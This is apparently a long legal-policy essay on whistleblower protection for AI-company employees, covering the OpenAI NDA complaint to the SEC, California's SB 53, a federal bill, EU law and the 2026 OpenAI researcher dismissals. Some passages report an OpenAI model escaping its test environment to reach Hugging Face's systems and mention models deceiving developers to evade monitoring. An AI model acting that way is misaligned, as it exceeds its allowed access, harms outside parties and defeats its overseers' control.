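Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the group for offering so few details. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in that day's *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer acknowledged that the signers' agreements might explain the vagueness. That is plausible, since people allowed to criticize but not disclose would sound much like this. People with little to disclose would too, and an outsider could not tell which was the case.

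OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also created a hotline that let employees raise concerns anonymously with the company, but not with a regulator.

### The complaint to the SEC

The whistleblowers' lawyer was Stephen Kohn, the National Whistleblower Center chairman who later criticized the SEC for its small awards. His law firm filed a formal complaint with the SEC, then wrote to SEC chairman Gary Gensler on July 1, 2024, to press for a quick investigation. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024), he explained that the complaint covered both the agreements and any misconduct they might have scared employees out of reporting. The letter became public on July 13, when *The Washington Post* reported on a copy from a congressional source. The complaint, which had OpenAI's agreements attached as evidence, remains confidential.

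Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four violations. The most serious is that employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities. This resembles KBR's form and comes closest to the rule's own example, a confidentiality agreement that a company could enforce against someone who talked to the SEC. Having to ask for consent deters employees even if the company always grants it, because managers learn who is about to report them, which would make the SEC's promise of anonymity useless.

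Nicodemus, in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, reported a related allegation that employees had to tell the company about their communications with regulators. The SEC's enforcement director objected to this kind of advance notice when the agency announced the KBR case.

The whistleblowers objected that the non-disparagement clauses contained no exemption for reports to the SEC. Because these clauses restrict criticism rather than the disclosure of secrets, the whistleblowers relied on the rule's general ban on any action that impedes a report. It is hard to report fraud without criticizing the company that committed it. Kohn cited the SEC's 2022 case against Brink's, the security company, as a precedent.

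He also objected that employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential. An employee who cannot show the contract to the SEC cannot easily prove that it is unlawful. The closest precedent was the J.P. Morgan case, in which customers had to keep both their settlements and the terms secret.

The remaining allegation was that OpenAI made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. Kohn could cite many settlements over such waivers, dating back to 2016, and the SEC added seven more within ten weeks of the letter. But if OpenAI had gone to court, this would probably have been the charge most likely to fail, for the reason that applies to all award waivers.

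Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reported that Kohn's firm also pointed to the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The letter also cited a criminal law against harming someone in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. Contract wording alone would hardly amount to that crime, because prosecutors would need to show that an employer had intentionally punished someone for making such a report.

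Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell current and former employees about the violations and their right to report. He argued that the SEC should penalize OpenAI despite the changes it had made since May, and SEC practice supported him. KBR had paid a penalty even though it agreed to fix its wording, and Foot Locker later did the same.

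OpenAI told *The Washington Post* that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms answered part of the complaint about non-disparagement clauses, at least for the future, but OpenAI's statement did not address the alleged consent requirement or the award waivers. A policy that permits reports is some defense, but an employee who has signed a contract forbidding them may not know which applies. OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment for *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

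### Senator Grassley's questions and the SEC's silence

Senator Chuck Grassley had received a copy of the letter. On August 1, 2024, after his staff had twice spoken with OpenAI's staff and requested records, he wrote to Altman and asked for answers within two weeks. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities in that time, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

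The question about permission was the most revealing of the three because any refusals would have shown OpenAI using the consent requirement against particular people. If no one had requested permission, that would have been harder to interpret, since employees who feared the clause would not have asked.

At about the same time, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. He said that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, and that it had never used the equity provisions.

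No outcome of the SEC complaint is public. An SEC representative told Business Insider that the agency does not comment on whether whistleblower submissions exist. OpenAI is not among the companies known to have settled charges under Rule 21F-17. The SEC may never have opened an investigation, or it may have closed one without bringing a case, perhaps because it decided that OpenAI's changes were enough. An investigation could also still be open. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, which for an agreement from the spring of 2024 means until 2029.

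Kohn's letter relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he read as requiring agencies such as the SEC to use their existing powers against AI risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation did not affect Rule 21F-17, but it removed the basis for arguing that the SEC had a special reason to hurry.

### What a full win would have changed

Even if the SEC had granted every request, the fine would probably have been small. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement, OpenAI would have paid $1 million for a thousand agreements, and investors had valued the company at $90 billion. A fine of that size would have been too small to qualify the whistleblowers for an award. KBR, Monolith and Foot Locker all paid less than $1 million. The SEC can ask for much more, as it did from J.P. Morgan, but that firm's agreements had silenced customers of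 a regulated broker, and it is hard to know whether the SEC would have treated an AI company as severely.

A notice to current and former employees would have mattered more than the fine. KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact everyone in the United States who had signed its form since August 2011, send them the SEC's order and tell them that they did not need permission to talk to the government. At OpenAI, a similar notice would have reached people who had signed the old agreements and still believed that calling the SEC could cost them their equity. They already had the legal right to call, but many may not have known it, and few people would risk most of their wealth to find out.

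An order might also have led other AI companies to check their contracts, which was one of Kohn's aims. Press coverage had already given them a reason to do so, but companies can quietly reverse changes made because of bad publicity. An SEC order would have required OpenAI to obey the rule from then on and made a second violation much more serious.

Even then, Rule 21F-17 would have protected only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. OpenAI could have complied by adding one sentence that allowed such reports, while still forbidding employees to take the same information to a journalist or an outside safety researcher. Other laws limit some of those restrictions.

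Suppose an OpenAI researcher had found that a new model gave useful help with making a biological weapon, and the company had told investors nothing false about it. If the complaint had fully succeeded, the researcher could have called the SEC without fear of being penalized under the contract. But the SEC's staff would have had no securities violation to investigate and no duty to pass the warning on. The US AI Safety Institute, which the government had created in 2023 to test advanced models, could have understood the finding but had no power to make OpenAI act on it.

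## Which warnings about AI the law protects

Whether an employer can lawfully punish someone for a warning about AI depends largely on what the warning is about, and statutes differ in which subjects they cover. A lawbreaking standard protects employees only when they report something they believe violates a law or rule, while a danger standard protects them when they report a threat to the public, even if no rule forbids it.

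### Lawbreaking and danger

Most US law for private-sector employees uses the lawbreaking standard, partly because Congress has written whistleblower protection one industry at a time. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the Enron fraud led to Sarbanes-Oxley and the 2008 financial crisis led to Dodd-Frank. These laws mainly protect people who report breaches of the rules that govern the relevant industry. The lawbreaking standard is also easier to apply, because an employer or a judge can compare the report with the text of a rule. Under a danger standard, a judge who may know nothing about the technology has to decide how serious a risk was.

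A standard that protects only reports of lawbreaking leaves out many more warnings in AI than in aviation, because federal law has few safety rules written for AI models. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 22 groups wrote to the Senate in 2025 that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal."

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." Courts have interpreted that phrase for decades. A leading case concerned Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police. The government fired her after she told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and a parkway less safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court explained that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how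 soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not count. Chambers eventually got her job back, although no catastrophe had happened or was imminent.

A few laws give similar protection to private employees, including railroad workers who report a hazardous safety condition in good faith and employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Some staff at AI developers that sell to the government may therefore already be protected, but a court might require the danger to be connected to the contract.

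New York's exception is broader. Section 740 of its Labor Law once protected only employees who reported an actual violation that also endangered the public. Since January 2022, it has protected employees who reasonably believe they are reporting either a violation or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The law covers every industry, so it applies to an AI developer's New York office. It generally does not protect employees in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

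### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the two standards. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which it calls frontier developers. Under the clause that FindLaw reproduces, a developer may not punish a covered employee, or bind one by contract to stay silent, for reporting either of two things:

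- the developer has violated SB 53's own transparency rules
- its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe it.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of a few listed ways. These include giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user.

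This threshold depends more on the size of the harm than on its likelihood. The definition covers a modest but real chance of an attack that would kill thousands, but not a near-certain accident that would injure 20 people. The single-incident requirement also excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. If a chatbot's bad medical advice to millions of people killed a few hundred of them one by one, the danger would not meet the definition, even if an employee saw it coming.

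SB 53 also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and, if someone is hurt, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* also lists cases, even without an injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

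Tech Policy Press called this definition of critical safety incidents unprecedented and a high bar. The bar is a little lower than it looks, because no incident has to have happened as long as the employee's job involves preventing or handling one. But the law does not specify how large a part of the job that must be. An engineer who protects model weights probably qualifies, but one who trains models and happens to notice alarming behavior may not.

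California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside this group if they report to a government agency or a superior what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law. SB 53 is a state law, so this protection covers an accountant who tells the state attorney general that the company has violated it. The narrow definition therefore matters mainly when an employee reports a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law.

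#### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates a violation or a catastrophic danger. This standard is easier to meet than reasonable cause, because a sincere belief can be unreasonable. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. Officers and directors do not receive the parts about reports that accuse them.

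At Boeing, the chief project engineer did not know about the ten-second simulator test. Regular summaries to directors would make such ignorance less likely if an employee used the channel. But anonymity will offer little protection when only four people have seen the test result.

### The proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five co-sponsors from both parties, would cover far more people than SB 53. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, whatever its size and whatever their job. They could report three kinds of things if they reasonably believed them to be true:

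- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

No minimum number of deaths applies, and the third category does not require any violation or danger to the public.

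The bill borrows its procedure and burden of proof from AIR21 but adds a kick-out provision, which lets the employee go to federal court and ask for a jury if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. An employee who wins gets their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

The bill gives employees up to six years to sue in court, but they must first complain to the Labor Department, and AIR21's procedure allows only 90 days for that. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss the deadline to complain. Congress could avoid this by stating a separate deadline for the complaint.

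#### The "failure to appropriately respond" condition

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* but want Congress to delete this condition, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that employees would have to prove both the danger and the company's inadequate response, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. Three of the four authors also wrote the Tech Policy Press article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two pieces are not independent assessments.

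This somewhat overstates the burden. The bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation as the bill defines it, so the employee should not have to prove that the response was actually inadequate. The condition may also be meant to keep employees from claiming protection merely for disagreeing with a careful decision.

But the phrase creates a problem with timing. When a researcher discovers a danger and tells a manager, the company has not yet failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might leave that first warning unprotected and cover only a second one, given after the company has done too little. Most people would want the first warning to be the safest one to give. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the phrase, which would solve this.

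They also object that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, although states have written most of the new rules on AI. An employee who reported a violation of SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the violation also broke a federal law or involved a serious danger.

#### Pay, visas and contracts

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The bill doubles lost pay but does not mention equity, and courts disagree about whether unvested shares count. If a court counted only cash, doubling it would give a whistleblowing engineer roughly one year's total pay for each year lost, which would make up for the missing equity but add nothing for the ordeal. If the shares had risen sharply in the meantime, the engineer would be worse off than a colleague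 who had kept quiet.

An employee whose work visa depends on their employer may have to leave the country after being dismissed, and the bill does not address immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work while their complaints are pending.

The bill also prevents contracts from waiving the rights it creates, but it does not forbid companies to include silencing clauses. An employee who doesn't know that such a clause is unenforceable may obey it. SB 53 bans the silencing contracts themselves for covered employees, much as Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC.

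#### Where the proposals stand

The bill has made little visible progress. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on May 15, 2025, the day Grassley introduced it. On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed an amendment to the defense bill, which often carries unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment among hundreds that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table," which left them available for a later vote.

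Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to the bill and credit it with adding contractors, but the bill already covered them.

Senate Democrats then blocked the defense bill on July 14 over the war with Iran (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate version that had still passed only the Armed Services Committee. The committee had finished that version before Grassley and Coons filed their amendment.

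The Senate had not adopted the amendment by then. It could still become law if the full Senate voted for it or if negotiators added it to the final text. Presidents have signed the last five defense bills between December 18 and 27, so the decision normally comes late in the year.

The House's drafts included a narrower proposal. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a subcommittee's plan for the Defense Department to track AI incidents and weaknesses in its own systems, with some protection for people who disclose them. The details were vague, and the program would not cover a developer's work for other customers.

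Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, was a bipartisan draft in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that it has its own whistleblower clauses and, like the other federal proposals, gets most of the basics right, including a reasonable-belief standard, protection for reports inside and outside the company, and a ban on contracts that force disputes into private arbitration. They ranked Grassley's bill first because it protects reports of danger. None of the federal proposals they discussed would pay an award.

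### European law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects reports of lawbreaking, and the EU's AI Act extends it to reports of AI Act violations. This can protect reports of danger too, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that ignores a grave risk may therefore be violating the Act, and an employee who reports the risk can report it as a violation.

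The Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who work for suppliers, as long as they learned the information through work and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. They can also report a reasonable suspicion that a violation is very likely to happen. If the employer then punishes them, the law presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. EU countries carry out the Directive through their own laws, so remedies vary, and the Directive does not require any award.

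In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool that lets people who work with the developers of those models report anonymously in any official EU language. The office can send back questions without learning the person's identity. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialized in AI. Two of them, Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, advised on it.

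The tool had been running for eight months when the AI Act's whistleblower clause began to apply on August 2, 2026. Anyone who reported a violation of the Act before then had to rely on another EU rule for protection. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, but it left the date for the whistleblower clause unchanged. A delay to the high-risk rules still affects employees indirectly, because there is no violation of those rules to report until they apply.

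An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but a European court would have little power to reverse a dismissal in California.

### How the texts compare

| | SB 53 (California) | Section 740 (New York) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Employees, contractors and former ones | Almost anyone with a work connection |
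| What they may report | Violations of SB 53; danger from a catastrophic risk | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger | Violations of federal law; poor response to a substantial and specific danger; theft risks | Violations of the AI Act |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Main remedies | Court order during the case; legal fees | Reinstatement, lost pay, possible punitive damages | Reinstatement, double lost pay, damages | Set by each country |
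| Award | None | None | None | None required |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force in this form since January 2022 | Not passed; amendment pending in mid-October 2026 | Applies to AI Act reports since August 2026 |

SB 53's list of remedies is short, as Tech Policy Press complained. An employee who lost a year's pay would probably have to claim it under California's general employment law. But SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as AIR21, which is likely to affect the outcome of a case more than the list of remedies does.

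### Three test cases

#### A broken promise

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its published safety framework not to release any model that fails a certain test, then releases one that failed.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the release is a violation, and a covered employee can report it without arguing about how dangerous the model is. California's general whistleblower law protects the company's other employees. If the company made the promise only in an interview, breaking it would not by itself violate SB 53. But SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so an employee would have something to report if the company kept repeating the promise after breaking it.

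In this case the federal bill offers weaker protection than SB 53, although it covers many more people. Breaking the framework violates state law, which the bill doesn't cover, so the employee would have to show a substantial and specific danger or find a federal violation, such as misleading investors. In Europe the employee would be protected if the test concerned a systemic risk that the AI Act required the company to reduce. If the company had held the model back, the employee would probably have no violation to report anywhere.

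#### A danger below the threshold

In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment through a previously unknown weakness and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen this and warned the government.

SB 53 would probably not have protected the warning, because it would be hard to argue that a break-in at one company threatened 50 people or $1 billion in property. California's general law requires a violation, and anti-hacking laws usually apply only to intentional break-ins. The New York standard would fit much better, since the danger was concrete and close. The federal bill would too, if the employee reasonably believed that OpenAI was not dealing with the risk.

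Which warnings European law protects depends on whether a serious incident has already happened. The developer of a model with systemic risk must report such an incident, and one person's death can make an incident serious. An employee who revealed that the company had hidden one would be reporting a violation involving far less harm than SB 53 requires. Before an incident, the employee would need grounds to think that the company was neglecting a duty under the AI Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks.

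A high threshold also gives an employee who sees a moderate danger at a California developer a reason to describe it as a potential catastrophe, perhaps by arguing that a model able to escape a test environment could later evade control altogether. That argument may be correct, but a regulator that receives only descriptions of catastrophes will find it harder to tell which reports to read first.

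#### A fear about a future model

A researcher believes that the model her company will train in two years could escape human control. She has read the literature and thought hard about the subject, but no test result or internal document shows that it could.

None of these laws clearly protects her if she reports this fear. SB 53, New York law and the federal bill all require the danger to be both specific and substantial. Under the *Chambers* factors, a distant harm that depends on uncertain events counts against protection, even if the harm would be terrible. European law requires at least a reasonable suspicion that a violation is very likely. Several signers of the "Right to Warn" letter seem to have been in much the same position.

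She could have a stronger claim if she reported what the company is doing now. Perhaps it has canceled tests that its framework requires, or has forecast that its next model will cross a danger level for which it has no safeguards. The requirement of specificity excludes many sincere warnings, but it also encourages employees to report facts that a regulator can check and use. It leaves out people who have good judgment but don't yet have evidence. Because AI is developing quickly, some of them will be proved right only after it is too late to act.

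### How broad protection should be

Critics of SB 53 mainly object to how few people it covers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft would have protected reports of "critical risk" and of misstatements about how a company managed it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had sought. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the covered group "unclearly-defined" and notes that the law does not protect outside organizations that evaluate models.

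The law's vagueness about whom it protects may do as much harm as its narrowness. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, and it is unclear whether that would have made him responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. He would have had to decide whether the law covered him before speaking, with his job at stake and no court decisions to guide him.

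Outside evaluators are perhaps the most surprising omission. Developers give them early access to models to look for dangers, and they might see that a company had reported only its favorable results. But they work for another organization, often without payment from the developer. Grassley's bill would probably not cover them either, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone who has a written agreement with a developer giving them access to a non-public system. They cite as a precedent the law on federal contractors, which protects people who do not work directly for the government.

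There is a reasonable case for a narrow law. Frontier developers hold secrets worth billions of dollars, and some, such as the details of a dangerous capability, could hurt the public if they spread. A broad right to report gives more people a lawful reason to copy documents and hand them over. An employee facing dismissal for poor work could also describe an ordinary disagreement about safety as a danger. An agency can receive more reports than it can read, especially if a few people send thousands, as happened at the SEC. A state office with little AI expertise might miss a serious warning among hundreds of vague ones.

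The argument about secrets is stronger against publication than against reports to the government. SB 53 lets employees take information only to government authorities and certain people inside the company, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not clearly protect someone who gives officials a secret to report a danger when no law has been broken, so a new standard protecting such reports would need a matching exception in that Act.

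Requiring reasonable cause and a specific danger excludes speculative reports more directly than limiting protection to certain jobs does, because a network engineer may have proof of a danger that a safety researcher can only guess at. Knowledge of a danger may also be scattered across departments, as it was at Boeing. California could therefore protect all of a frontier developer's employees, and outside evaluators, without accepting weaker evidence from any of them.

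Lowering the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion would be a bigger change, bringing in many more reports, including some about harms other agencies already handle, such as defective products or fraud. A legislature worried about too many reports could start with a lower number, or adopt New York's wording for AI developers alone.

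## Whom an employee may tell: the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Whistleblower laws also limit whom an employee may tell. They list protected recipients, the people or offices an employee can safely warn, and the lists differ from law to law.

| Law | Supervisor | Agency | Legislators | Press | Outside safety organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 | Yes | Any federal agency | Yes, as part of the federal government | Not listed | Not listed |
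| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, or someone working for the company who can investigate misconduct | Any federal regulator or law enforcement agency | Any member or committee of Congress | No | Not listed |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | The SEC | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | No | No |
| California's general law | Yes, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency | Yes, if they are holding an inquiry | Not listed | Not listed |
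| SB 53 | Yes, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The state attorney general or a federal authority | Probably, as a federal authority | Not listed | Not listed |
| EU directive | Yes, through the company's reporting channel | Designated national authorities and EU bodies | Last resort or emergency | Last resort or emergency | Probably the same as the press |

None of the American laws in the table lists journalists, but employees have argued that the laws should still protect them when they talk to the press. In 2007 Boeing fired two auditors, Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a federal agency, and the auditors argued that a newspaper article could bring information to officials. In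 *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court disagreed, because Congress had listed the recipients it wanted the law to cover and the media were not among them. Under the auditors' reading, the list would have excluded hardly anyone, since officials read newspapers.

The EU directive lets an employee go public if an authority has failed to act in time, which normally means within three months. The employee can go public immediately if the public is in imminent danger, or if going to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or a cover-up. The directive's preamble gives the media, elected officials and civil society organizations as examples of recipients. An outside safety organization would probably count as a civil society organization, but the employee would still have to be reporting a violation of EU law.

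Employees can also consult a lawyer, one of the recipients that the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers. The lawyer can then take the matter to an agency, in some cases without naming the client.

### Why the lists are short

Officials can demand documents, question witnesses and order a company to stop, and a supervisor can fix the problem. A private organization can only advise the company or publish what it has learned.

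Secrecy is another reason for a short list. A federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets commits a crime, and a supervisor usually already has a right to see the information. An outside organization's duty to keep a secret depends on what it has agreed to, and an employee who contacts it privately may not know what that is. A short list also lets employees and employers work out in advance what the law allows. If the list included any outsider whom the employee sincerely trusted, it would be hard to exclude a competitor.

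Some whistleblower laws protect disclosures to a wider range of people, including reporters. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government was about to take marshals off some overnight flights to save money. The government dropped the plan after members of Congress protested, and later fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act covered him because no statute prohibited the disclosure. Government employees have a good claim to this wider protection, since the agency they accuse may be the one that would otherwise receive their report.

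Employees of AI companies can make a similar argument. The case for short lists depends on some official being able to understand a warning and act on it, as the FAA can in aviation. No American agency approves AI models before their release, and an attorney general's office may have nobody who can tell whether a test result is alarming. The people best able to judge a finding about AI risk sometimes work at small nonprofits that none of the American laws mention.

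### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around October 1, 2026. Wang had co-led its work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer.

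OpenAI first said that the three researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company answered the next day with a public statement and an internal memo (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In the statement, OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not explain what each researcher had done.

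The letter, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives three quite different accounts.

Korbak's case concerns his work with METR. The three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. He later said that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

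Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required extensive contact with people outside OpenAI. He said he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. According to him, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations."

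Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She said she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. She described no disclosure to anyone outside OpenAI. If her account is complete, her case does not concern protected recipients, although most of the public argument has treated the three cases as a group.

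These details come only from the researchers, and OpenAI disputed their version of events. Balesni's account implies that he shared some materials, so he and OpenAI may disagree mainly about whether what remained in them was still sensitive. The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said they were, while the researchers wrote that conduct considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. Dated copies of the policies would do much to settle this.

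In the letter, the researchers denied being the source of an article in *The Information* about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they also denied ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

#### The Signal chats

Before firing the researchers, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI had itself let Redwood and METR in for six days to study the Hugging Face breach.

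Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Many people use them out of habit, and a safety researcher has more reason than most to worry about stolen conversations. But disappearing messages also delete the record that might have cleared the researchers, and a company investigating a leak would understandably find their use suspicious.

Press reports differ on what kind of information OpenAI was worried about. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. The article also noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room that executives used, which may help explain why the company was so alert to leaks. Model designs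 would be valuable to competitors, but a safety researcher would also want to discuss them if a new design made a model harder to monitor.

### Whether the law protected them

Congressman Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers." In a post that Nolan quoted, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, declined to judge the dismissals because he did not know what information the researchers had shared or with whom. He explained that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. If the researchers had told outside safety organizations, he knew of no law that protected them, and he thought the law "probably shouldn't." He added that this did not necessarily make it right for OpenAI to fire them.

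Bullock's account of the law fits the statutes in the table. SB 53 would not protect the researchers even if their jobs and the danger both met its conditions, because neither METR nor Redwood is among the recipients it lists. Sarbanes-Oxley is slightly less clear. Its phrase "working for the employer" could arguably cover an outsider whom a company hired to investigate misconduct, whereas California's law and SB 53 require the investigator to be a fellow employee. But METR would be a doubtful example of such an outsider, and the report would still have to concern shareholder fraud or another violation that Sarbanes-Oxley covers.

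Balesni might still have a claim, because he also talked to executives and board members, who are protected recipients. If he had told them he believed OpenAI was breaking the law, and that report contributed to his dismissal, California law would protect him unless OpenAI met the same burden of proof that AIR21 places on employers. But it would be hard to find a violation, because a design that makes a model harder to monitor is probably legal in itself. Releasing the model might violate SB 53 if OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework not to release such a model.

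The researchers could have taken a safer route by going to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Nolan reported that Bonta issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals, over cybersecurity incidents and risks related to its models. Both California laws list his office as a recipient for evidence of a violation, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act would also protect the disclosure of any trade secrets in that evidence. An employee could therefore be protected for emailing a document to Bonta's office, while sending the same document to Greenblatt on Signal could be grounds for dismissal.

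It is unclear whether any of the three has brought a legal claim. California generally allows three years to sue over whistleblower retaliation, so the lack of an early suit would be weak evidence that none will follow.

### The letter from House Democrats

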